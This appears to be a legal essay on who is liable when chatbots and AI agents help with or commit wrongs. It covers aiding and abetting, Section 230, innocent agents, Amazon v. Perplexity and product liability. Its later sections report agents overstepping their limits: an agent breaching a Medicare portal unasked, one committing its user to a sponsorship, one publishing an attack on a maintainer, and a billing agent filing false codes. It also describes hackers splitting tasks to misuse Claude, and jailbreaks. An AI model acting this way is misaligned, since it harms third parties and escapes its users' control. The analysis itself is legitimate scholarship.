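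OpenAI's best argument is that it lacked intent. Thousands of people might ask when a student union is busy, and none of the answers suggests that the company wanted a shooting to succeed. OpenAI has not stipulated to that sort of intent, as the publisher in *Rice v. Paladin* did. Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out the most important fact, what the person understood. A librarian who took the questions one at a time from different callers would be innocent, but someone who heard them all from one man in one conversation, and then told him when the building would be full, would be in serious legal trouble. ChatGPT received the questions from one man, but a prosecutor would have to explain why that counts as knowledge by the company or any of its employees.

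Uthmeier has said he wants to find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Only the first fits aiding and abetting well. What somebody should have done is a question of negligence, and knowing that "this type of dangerous behavior might take place", as he put it, is the kind of general awareness that was not enough in *Taamneh* or *Smith & Wesson*. Volokh also thinks a criminal case would be difficult. In September Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He would have less need for a new law if existing law clearly covered OpenAI, though his proposal does not prove that he doubts existing law.

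In a separate civil case, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over what Uthmeier's office called deceptive practices and harms to Floridians (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Consumer-protection claims like these concern what a company told the public about its product, so the state may not need to show that OpenAI took part in any crime. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month the state asked for an order to stop OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

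Victims have also sued. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. In another federal case, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. By mid-October, the widow of a man killed in the shooting had told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. At that point, the parties were still disputing whether the claims could go forward, not whether they were true.

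A February 2026 shooting in British Columbia raises the question of knowledge more directly. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI had banned the alleged attacker's account months earlier, and that the alleged attacker then opened another. It also reported that, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's posts and staff had considered telling the police but decided against it. If so, people at the company knew about a particular user, whereas OpenAI denies having had such knowledge in the Florida case. But failing to call the police is an omission, so it would count as aiding and abetting only if the company had a duty to report. Negligence seems a more natural claim here too.

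### Whether tools defeat the *Taamneh* defence

In all these cases, a person carried out the attack after a chatbot had, at most, answered questions. Suppose instead that Dana tells an agent about the plan to secretly read the former partner's email, and the agent obtains access and logs in. The former partner sues the agent's maker for aiding and abetting the intrusion, and the company relies on *Taamneh*.

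The partner has several good replies. The social media companies did not know about the nightclub attack and did nothing in particular for the attacker, whereas Dana's agent has a record of the target, the purpose and every step, and it chose those steps for this one task. The partner is also complaining about an act, because the company's product did the work, and not about a failure to stop Dana. Finally, if more help can make up for less knowledge, performing the intrusion is about as much help as anyone could give.

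The company can answer that all of this describes what its software processed. Aiding and abetting requires a guilty state of mind, and no employee had heard of Dana. (Whether a machine could have the necessary intent is a separate problem.) The company offers the same agent on the same terms to everybody, as the gun manufacturers did with their guns. It would say that adapting to each user is not "special treatment" when every user gets it, and that the recommendation algorithms in *Taamneh* also responded to individuals. If the company trained the agent to refuse break-ins, the log-in was a failure of its precautions and poor evidence that the company wanted Dana to succeed. Finally, the trade-off in *Taamneh* allows a weaker showing of knowledge but still requires some.

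*Direct Sales* gives the partner a partial answer. Nobody from the company ever met Tate, and the Court said that people can form conspiracies by post. It would be strange if a wholesaler could avoid liability by replacing the clerks who read the orders with software. But this wholesaler had employees, who received the Bureau's warnings and kept offering discounts, so the decision does not establish that a company knows whatever is in its computers.

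If every log counted as knowledge, companies would have a strong reason to read all of them, and Volokh asks how far people want AI tools to monitor them and guess whether they are planning crimes. But if no log counted, companies would have an incentive to stay ignorant, which worried Henderson and colleagues. Courts deal with part of this problem by treating deliberate ignorance of an obvious fact as knowledge, but that would not cover a company that had too many conversations to review.

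If an agent can use tools, the company running it seems to lose the part of the *Taamneh* defence that depends on being passive, but not the part that depends on not knowing about the particular crime. The company would probably win if the agent logged in before anyone had noticed anything. Its position would be much worse if an employee had read a warning about Dana's session and left the agent running, because the company would then know about a specific wrong and still be helping with it. The British Columbia case, by contrast, concerns what OpenAI failed to do after it closed the account.

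One company may develop the model, while another builds it into an app and sells Dana the subscription. The developer resembles a gun manufacturer two steps away from the dealer, while the app's owner deals with Dana directly. If the owner markets the app as a way to find out what an ex is hiding, it may have induced the intrusion even under the strict test in *Cox*. A supplier further up the chain can also face a claim. Rinkerman notes that the judge in *Garcia* let a claim go ahead that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' alleged wrongs. But Google allegedly helped one company that it knew well, rather than selling a service to millions of strangers.

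An assistant can decide whether to refuse before courts settle what its maker knows. Dana's statement is in the text the model is working from, so the model can take it into account even if no employee reads it. The factors in these cases may therefore be more useful for designing refusals than for predicting who will pay damages.

### Why Section 230 probably does not help

Internet companies often avoid such arguments by relying on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This federal statute prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post, for example, can usually sue whoever wrote it but not Facebook. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create or develop, even in part.

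For that reason, text that a model generates probably falls outside the protection. Dana supplies a question, and the model composes a plan that nobody had written before. Henderson and colleagues point out that models generally predict what should come next instead of copying from particular works, which weakens the argument a company could make that the model only rearranges what other people wrote in its training data. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), decided together with *Taamneh*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics would not be protected. His remark has no legal force, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

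Henderson and colleagues argue that whether protection applies depends on how a system works. They separately consider systems that only quote, systems that retrieve documents before answering, and systems trained on human feedback. An assistant that quotes three paragraphs from an email provider's help page to Dana has a fairly good claim to protection for them. Its claim is much weaker if it turns them into a plan for the partner's account.

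Section 230 fits acts the agent carries out even less well. When an agent logs in to an account, the harm comes from the access, not from information the company published, so holding the company responsible would not treat it as a publisher or speaker. There may be exceptions when the agent only passes on a user's words. If Dana writes a defamatory post and tells the agent to publish it unchanged, Dana has provided the information, and the company could reasonably argue it is in the same position as Facebook.

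The point also matters to Florida's criminal investigation. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, but it overrides conflicting state laws, and courts have applied this to state criminal laws. If the statute covered ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI could use it against a Florida prosecution but not a federal one.

### Slight encouragement in English law

English law can hold someone responsible for a smaller contribution than American civil law requires. The Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 applies to anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an offence, and Krook says that encouragement need not be substantial. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal considered a husband who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and answers "oh goody". That reply could be enough to make him an accessory to the murder. English law differs less from American criminal law,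 because American courts also convict people who played a small part in a crime if they meant to help.

In English law, an accessory must still intend to assist or encourage the crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing a crime is only evidence of that intention. But an accessory can intend to help without wanting the crime to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a judge gave the example of a man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer will use it for murder. The seller can be guilty of aiding the murder even if he cares only about the money. Under that approach, a supplier who knew what the Utica distillers were doing with his sugar would have been more likely to be convicted.

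An English court has sentenced a man for a crime that a chatbot encouraged. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a mental illness, told a companion he had created on the app Replika that he was an assassin. It replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise", and it later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. According to Krook, the judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted, but did not consider whether Replika's maker was responsible.

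Krook thinks that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. That seems right if the human took Chail seriously and meant to spur him on, but not if they thought he was playing a game. The chatbot gave him no useful information about weapons or the castle, so a rule against only dangerous instructions would not have covered these replies. Dana's assistant would make a similar mistake if it refused to log in to the partner's account but told Dana that reading the emails was a brilliant idea, because it would still be encouraging the intrusion.

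## Acting through an instrument: who has acted when the agent acts

Someone can be an accomplice only to a wrong that another person commits. This fits the cases in which Dana breaks into the former partner's account with an assistant's advice. When an agent logs in by itself, however, Dana has not touched the login page, and the software that did cannot commit a crime. The law has old answers to this problem because people have always been able to do harm through servants, animals and machines. Lawyers talk about instruments in at least three settings, and each makes a different person responsible:

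- Someone may use another person, or a thing, to commit a crime. If the person used does not know what is going on, lawyers call them an innocent agent, and the one who used them counts as the principal.
- Someone may own a dangerous thing, such as a car, and let others use it. Some laws make the owner pay for the harm that a careless user does with it.
- A company may sell a defective product and have to compensate the people it injures.

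### The poisoned apple

In 1573 English judges considered the case of Saunders, who wanted to kill his wife. Archer had advised him to use poison. Saunders gave his wife an apple containing arsenic, and she passed it to their daughter without knowing what was in it, as Hodder Education's *Transferred malice* recounts. The girl ate it and died. According to the summary in *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, Saunders was guilty of murdering his daughter, and his wife was innocent.

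The judges needed two rules to reach this result. Saunders's wife handed the apple to the child, but she was his innocent agent, so the law treated her act as his. He had not intended to kill the child, but under the rule of transferred malice, an intention to kill one person counts when someone else dies.

Archer was not an accessory to the girl's death, because he had advised a different killing. The law reporter Edmund Plowden added that Saunders watched his daughter eat the apple and let her finish it so that nobody would suspect him. Later writers have usually used this detail to explain why Archer was not liable: Saunders had knowingly allowed a second crime, in which Archer had no part. If Saunders had been out of the room, Archer might well have been guilty too.

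An AI assistant that gives Dana a plan is roughly in Archer's position. When the assistant logs in, it is in the position of the wife, or perhaps the apple, and the act is Dana's. The comparison with the wife is imperfect because she knew nothing, while an agent's records may contain Dana's whole plan. A human helper who knew that much would also be guilty. But no court can convict the agent, so its records do not shift any guilt away from Dana.

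An instrument may also reach the victim by a route that nobody planned. In *R v Michael* (1840), summarised in Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, a mother gave poison to another person and said it would do her child good. That person left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave some to the mother's son. The court treated the death as though she had given him the poison herself. Similarly, an agent's user often sets a goal and leaves the software to find a route. If Dana's agent fails to get in with one method and succeeds with another, Dana has still caused the intrusion.

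### Causing a crime under federal law

Under American federal law (18 U.S.C. 2(b)), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would have been a federal offence had that person, or someone else, performed it directly. According to the official notes to the 1948 revision, the provision covers a crime committed through "an innocent agent or instrumentality", so the intermediary need not be human.

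The Supreme Court applied the section in *Pereira v. United States* (1954). Pereira had swindled a widow, and he took a cheque drawn on a Los Angeles bank to a bank in El Paso, whose staff sent it to California in the usual way. The Court held that Pereira had caused the cheque to cross state lines, which was part of a federal offence, even though innocent bank employees sent it. A court could say much the same about someone who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to work out the tool calls.

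The section treats Dana as if Dana had typed the password. In the lawful version of the example, typing it would not be an offence, so having an agent type it is not one either. The AI company is harder to convict, because a prosecutor would have to prove that it wilfully caused the break-in. A user who asked for something lawful may also lack the necessary state of mind if the agent commits a crime no one asked for.

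### How Comet shops on Amazon

*Amazon v. Perplexity*, the case in which the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who accesses an account, began as a dispute about shopping. Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional AI assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, described what happens when a user asks it to find something on Amazon:

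1. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser.
2. It sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The assistant follows the instructions in the browser, which is the only part of the system that communicates with Amazon's servers.

Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, but Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the assistant and let Amazon block it. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist demand before it sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

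On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. She thought Perplexity was probably entering customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and set it aside on 4 August.

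Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout without Apple entering Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser passively displays pages, while Comet's assistant moves around the store on instructions from Perplexity's servers. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in (quoted in a news report on Stockopedia).

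### Whose tool it was

The Ninth Circuit relied on the wording of the CFAA rather than adopting the Safari comparison. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person, and accessing a computer means entering it. The assistant is not a person, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

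The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges interpret a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It was concerned that, if Perplexity were an intruder, a customer who had asked it to buy batteries might be guilty of aiding and abetting the intrusion.

The argument about "whoever" does not rule out Perplexity as the offender, because the word includes companies. Calling the assistant a tool rules out only the assistant itself. It leaves open whose tool it was, since the customer chose the task and Perplexity's servers determined the clicks.

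The path of the data seems to have decided the case. Ropes & Gray advise developers that a design is less likely to cause trouble under the CFAA if the user's device contacts the website than if the agent contacts it directly. This is sensible advice, but the path of the data is an unreliable basis for deciding who has acted, because a company could move the same browser from the customer's laptop to its own data centre without changing who makes any of the decisions.

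The path of the data cannot be the whole test either. Suppose a hacker takes control of someone's laptop and uses it to empty the owner's bank account. The hacker's computer never contacts the bank, but we would still say that the hacker broke in. The Ninth Circuit left room for such cases by declining to decide whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers.

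The ruling was also preliminary and covered only the two computer-access statutes. In a footnote the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents apply to customers who use them. The customers may therefore be the ones in breach of contract, even if they thought they were just using a browser.

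Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's post, compares the case with one that Ticketmaster won in 2007 against RMG, a supplier of software that brokers used to buy tickets for popular events. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. Goldman suggests that a supplier may become the legally relevant actor if it gives enough of this kind of help, although nobody can yet say how much is enough.

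On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' control over the agents that enter their systems. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### A friend with a key and a shotgun

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it rewarded users who invited others to join and caused invitations to go to those users' friends inside Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power carried on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the decision as holding that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have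 willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing to access the platform after such a letter is unauthorised.

The court in *Power Ventures* used an analogy that fits Judge Tung's picture of the key. A woman lends a friend the key to her safe deposit box, and the friend brings a shotgun to the bank. Her permission lets the friend open the box, but the bank can still ban the friend from the building.

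In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit replied that the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether it had permission. Cooley also distinguishes the cases on technical grounds, because Power's own systems caused the messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's machine. Together, the two decisions mean that a company that enters a site needs permission from both the site and the customer. If the customer enters using the company's tool, the site may have to rely on its contract with the customer instead.

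This complicates the lawful version of Dana's request. Suppose the firm owns the account, but its email provider has forbidden AI agents and has told the AI company to stop sending them. If the agent runs on the AI company's servers, the company may be in Power's position. If it runs in Dana's browser, the company is probably in Perplexity's. The provider's objection and Dana's right to the emails are the same in both cases.

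### When a vendor does the employer's job

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal trial judge in California considered what the software did, not the path the data took. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. All of them turned him down. He said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

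Workday argued that it was a software supplier and did not make hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main discrimination claims to go ahead. She reasoned that the federal statutes cover an employer's "agents", and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates. She contrasted Workday's software with simpler tools such as spreadsheets, which do not take part in the decision. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a much larger group of applicants. She did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated.

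The "agent" in *Mobley* is Workday, not its software. If a court asked the same question about shopping, Perplexity would look more like an actor, because customers have it do the comparing and clicking. But Congress expressly included agents in the discrimination statutes, and the CFAA has no similar provision. The difference makes sense, because a law against discrimination would be easy to avoid if an employer could buy its decisions from a supplier that had no legal duty to applicants.

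In *Mobley*, the vendor's responsibility can exist alongside the employer's. An act may belong to more than one person, although the Ninth Circuit wrote as though either the user or Perplexity, but not both, had accessed the site. If Dana's agent picks the method, writes the deceptive message and logs in, a court could hold Dana responsible for the intrusion and the company responsible for the part it performed. A criminal court would still need evidence of the company's guilty state of mind, but a civil court might not, depending on the claim.

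### The order to prosecute users

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly deals with defending government and private computer systems and with a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models. Only section 4 is about criminals, and it directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. Its examples include "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

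The order does not create a crime, because only Congress can do that, and it does not define who "employs" an agent. In ordinary English the user does, which agrees with the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA. Dana would be an obvious defendant. A prosecutor could allege that Dana accessed the account, and rely on section 2(b) in case another court decided that the software had accessed it. The message in which Dana poses as someone else might also support a wire fraud charge, but only if Dana was trying to obtain money or property. Wanting to read the partner's emails out of spite would probably not be enough.

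### Crimes made of lawful errands

Agents can also act through people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise paid jobs for humans. One agent advertised for someone to meet its user, David, at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. An agent with a payment card and an account on a site like this can hire someone to drive a van or taste a restaurant's food without needing a robot.

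Harmless errands can add up to a crime. In one of Krook's examples, a user wants to rob a bank, and the agent hires people to rent a van, drive it to a certain place, and teach the user to shoot and pick locks. In another, an agent divides the preparations for a terrorist attack into purchases and bookings that are all legal. A person who accepted one of these jobs might not know what it was for.

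Criminal law deals with this fairly well when there is a guilty user. The taskers who know nothing are innocent, and the user who intends the combined result is responsible for it, as Saunders was. Suppose Dana's agent pays one person to find out which school the former partner attended and another to look up an old address, then uses the answers to get past the email provider's security questions. Dana has caused the break-in, and neither tasker has done anything wrong.

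Splitting up the work can also make a model the unknowing helper. Krook mentions Chinese hackers who used Anthropic's model Claude in 2025 to attack about thirty targets. Anthropic reported that the hackers had broken the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. A model that receives one such task at a time is in much the same position as the tasker who rents the van.

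Krook analyses five scenarios: an agent that commits a crime by itself, a criminal user, a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users, and a network of agents that instruct one another. Each has four possible defendants (the user, the agent, the developer and the tasker), which gives twenty outcomes. By Krook's count, liability is clear in only one, depends on what a party knew, intended or neglected in ten, and is absent in nine.

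This count makes the "responsibility gap" look larger than it is. Five of the twenty entries are for the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario. And in a robbery with one guilty user and several innocent helpers, the user is still liable. An unidentified user is a serious problem, but mainly one for the police, because the law would hold that person responsible if anyone could find them. Krook rightly points out that the authorities might then be tempted to go after the taskers, as the only people they can identify.

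The network of agents may be the hardest scenario. Krook compares it to a terrorist organisation divided into cells, in which no branch has the whole plan. If a user built the network to commit a crime, the old rule still applies. But if the user set up a lawful project that went wrong several agents later, there may be no guilty mind at any level.

### English cases that have changed

Krook's use of several English authorities needs correcting. Krook writes that if an agent commits a bigger crime of the same kind as the one the user intended, the user is responsible if they foresaw it as a possibility. This claim relies on *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985). In its summary of *Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court (2016) stated that *Chan Wing-siu* had taken "a wrong turning", so foresight alone is no longer enough.

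The change does not protect everyone who hoped to avoid violence. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court rules earlier cases wrong to treat ‘foresight’ as sufficient test* explains that the intention can be conditional. A user who tells hired robbers to hurt the guard only if they have to may prefer that nobody gets hurt, but still intends to help them hurt the guard if necessary.

A more basic difficulty is that *Chan Wing-siu* and *Jogee* concern people who help or encourage another person's crime. They can apply to a user and the human robbers, but not to a user and an AI agent, because the agent is not a person who can commit a robbery. A court should instead ask what Dana intended to bring about by using the agent. Similarly, conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so Dana cannot conspire with software alone.

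Krook also uses *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), in which Leak, who knew that his wife did not consent, persuaded his drunken friend Cogan to have sex with her. A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction because he had believed she was consenting, and upheld Leak's. Krook writes incorrectly that nobody charged Cogan. The actual outcome makes the case more useful than Krook's version does, because it shows that the person who arranges a crime can remain guilty after a court has cleared the person who carried it out.

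Krook's analysis is also out of date on people who help with a crime that never takes place. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it is an offence in England and Wales to do something capable of assisting a crime, with the necessary state of mind, even if nobody goes on to commit it. A tasker who knowingly trains a bank robber can therefore be guilty even if the robbery never happens. Krook says such helpers generally escape liability unless they encouraged the crime, which was broadly the position at common law.

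Taskers who merely feel uneasy are in a better legal position. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought cutting equipment that thieves later used to break into a bank. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* explains that knowing the type of crime and intending to assist it is enough to make a helper liable, but knowing only about some illegal venture is not. A tasker who finds it odd that a stranger wants a van at midnight is therefore not an accomplice to robbery, though one whom the agent has told about the robbery probably is. Krook adds that deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge.

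### Cars, wild animals and agents

Criminal law requires a guilty mind for most serious offences, so someone may be harmed without anyone having committed a crime. Florida law offers a model for a civil rule that doesn't require the owner to be at fault. In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court treated the car as a dangerous instrumentality and held that an owner who lets somebody else drive it is liable if that person drives carelessly and injures someone, even if the owner chose a sober, experienced driver.

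The rule has limits. An owner is generally not liable for a thief's driving. A Florida statute caps the damages that a private owner must pay for a borrower's carelessness, and since 2005 a federal statute has protected rental companies that were not themselves negligent. Influence alone is also not enough to make someone liable. In *Aurbach v. Gallina* (2000), the Florida Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to a person who had no property interest in the car.

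This model could apply to an AI agent in two ways. If the AI company is like the owner and Dana is like the driver, the company would have to compensate the former partner even if it knew nothing about Dana. If Dana is like the owner and the agent is like the driver, Dana would have to pay for the agent's mistakes. The second version suits a user who leaves an agent to work unsupervised. It is less useful when Dana orders a break-in, because Dana is liable anyway.

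Ownership is a poor basis for applying the rule to agents, because the user rents access to a model that one company trained and another may have built into a product. Control over what the agent can reach seems a better basis, since the same model may be harmless with a weather tool and dangerous with a company's bank account. A legislature could, for instance, limit the rule to agents that can move money or enter private accounts, as Florida's courts limited theirs to things such as cars. Applying the rule to advice would make little sense, because a careless driver can injure a pedestrian directly, while an explanation of account recovery has no effect until someone uses it.

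Krook suggests borrowing from England's Animals Act 1971 instead. The user would be the agent's "keeper" and would be strictly liable if the agent were dangerous, for example because it had no safeguards. Krook thinks liability would still depend on whether the keeper knew of the danger. That is true of ordinary animals under the Act, such as a dog with a habit of attacking people. But the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable without proof that the particular animal had shown signs of aggression. The analogy is therefore stricter than Krook thinks, and a legislature that adopted it would have to decide which agents to treat like dangerous species.

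### When the agent is a defective product

Product liability concerns defects in what a company sold, so the injured person does not have to prove that the company took part in anyone's crime. American law recognises three main kinds of defect: a mistake in manufacturing, an unsafe design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. Unsafe design is the most promising ground for a claim over a harmful agent, but in many states the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

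The claim works only if the agent, or the relevant part of it, is a product. The judge in *Garcia* separated defects in an app from the ideas it expressed, and *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, helps to explain why. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, but distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to *use* a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

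An assistant's explanation of how to recover an account is close to the encyclopedia. When the assistant logs in itself, it is further from the encyclopedia than a compass is, because a pilot still has to read the compass and steer. Product liability therefore fits harm caused by an assistant's actions better than harm caused by its advice, although the same company and the same model may supply both.

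The former partner would still face difficulties, because product liability usually covers injuries to people and damage to their property, and secretly reading someone's emails may cause neither. The partner would have a clearer claim if the agent had wiped a computer. The European Union's new product liability directive goes further. It expressly covers software and allows claims for destroyed or corrupted data, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

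The company may also argue that Dana misused the agent. As Krook notes, American plaintiffs may have to show that nobody substantially altered a product after the company sold it. A user who jailbreaks an agent, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, has arguably altered it. The defence is weak if the company could easily have foreseen the trick, and weaker still if Dana just asked and the agent complied.

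The partner's lawyers would then have to say what a better design would have done. For the partner, a useful safeguard would stop the agent if it found no sign that Dana is allowed to open the account. A screen asking the user to approve each log-in protects users from their agents but does little for anyone else, because Dana would click "approve".

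## Intent when the actor is a machine

So far, Dana has wanted the break-in. Suppose instead that Dana asks an agent to find out what the former partner promised a supplier, expecting it to search the firm's own files. The agent finds no answer there, but it comes across an old password and uses it to log in to the partner's email. The partner suffers the same intrusion, but Dana did not want it, nobody at the AI company knew about it, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind.

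The borrowed doctrines are hardest to apply in cases like this. A court could easily treat the log-in as Dana's act or the company's. But a conviction for hacking, fraud, solicitation or aiding and abetting also requires mens rea (a guilty mind), and the rule about innocent agents does not supply it. Saunders was guilty of what his wife did with the apple because he had meant to kill. If nobody meant any harm, there is no guilty mind to combine with the agent's act.

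### Acts that nobody requested

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If an agent did the same in the United States without anyone asking it to, prosecuting under the CFAA would be awkward, because the prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the access.

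Yao describes two other cases. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc (about $31,000) corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In the other case, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had given it wide freedom, including permission to blog, and reportedly did not read the post before it went up.

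Contract law can deal with the sponsorship without examining anyone's state of mind. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court judged his words and conduct by how they would have looked to a reasonable buyer, and enforced the agreement. If Heyneman led the organisers to believe that the agent could make deals for him, this deal might bind him even though he never wanted it.

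Criminal law has less room for such solutions, because a conviction expresses blame. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) imagine a struggling hospital that uses an agent to assign billing codes and send invoices to the federal government. The hospital programs it to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent starts assigning false codes that inflate the payments. A person who did this "knowingly and willfully" could go to prison for up to ten years. But nobody at the hospital knew, and careless supervision is not enough for this offence. Peterson and Nolette think the hospital would also be difficult to convict, because a federal appeals court has held that a corporation's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees.

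In their second example, a trading firm's agent relies on an out-of-date copy of federal law and concludes that it may "spoof" the market, that is, place orders it intends to cancel. A human trader who made the same mistake about the law would probably still have acted "knowingly", since that word usually requires knowledge of the facts, not of the law. The example is difficult because, as in the hospital case, no human knew the facts.

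### Reasonable care in place of intent

One solution, proposed by Ayres and Balkin (2024) in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, is to hold the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards, which assess what someone did regardless of what they were thinking. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human wrongdoer, those who design, maintain and use an AI system would be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Where humans already face a stricter rule, such as a trustee's duty to serve a client with the highest care, the same rule would apply to a company that used AI for the job. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with a machine.

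They discuss a chatbot that answers a question about someone's criminal record with a list of invented crimes. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model lied. A court should instead treat the chatbot as a badly designed product and consider whether the developer chose its training material carefully, filtered and tested the output, and kept the system up to date. For the log-in that Dana did not request, a court could similarly use evidence to determine whether the company had tested what its agent does when it finds a password, and whether Dana had given the agent more access than the task needed.

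The proposal is much harder to accept for serious crimes, because people who were only careless could be convicted of offences that now require knowledge. A hospital manager could go to prison for fraud after merely choosing the wrong software. Ayres and Balkin include criminal law in the problem they describe, but their two detailed applications, defamation and copyright, are mainly civil. Peterson and Nolette point out that due process generally requires proof of personal blameworthiness before the state imprisons someone. An Iowa court would accept criminal liability for another person's act only if the penalty was slight, the conviction carried no damaging stigma and the defendant had been at least negligent. Liability may still be possible for lesser offences, since under federal food and drug law a corporate officer can be guilty of a misdemeanour without having known about the violation.

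Ayres and Balkin also propose presuming that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption is hard to reconcile with the standard of reasonable care, under which the company's care would be a defence. If a foreseeable log-in counts as intentional, the company might be liable for an intentional wrong however careful it had been.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

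Gervais and Nay keep the concept of intent but argue that, in law, it was never simply a report on someone's inner life. Courts usually infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A court should therefore treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional when that serves the purpose of a particular legal rule, and then assign the consequences to the humans responsible for the system. They propose five factors:

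- how far the system chose its own methods
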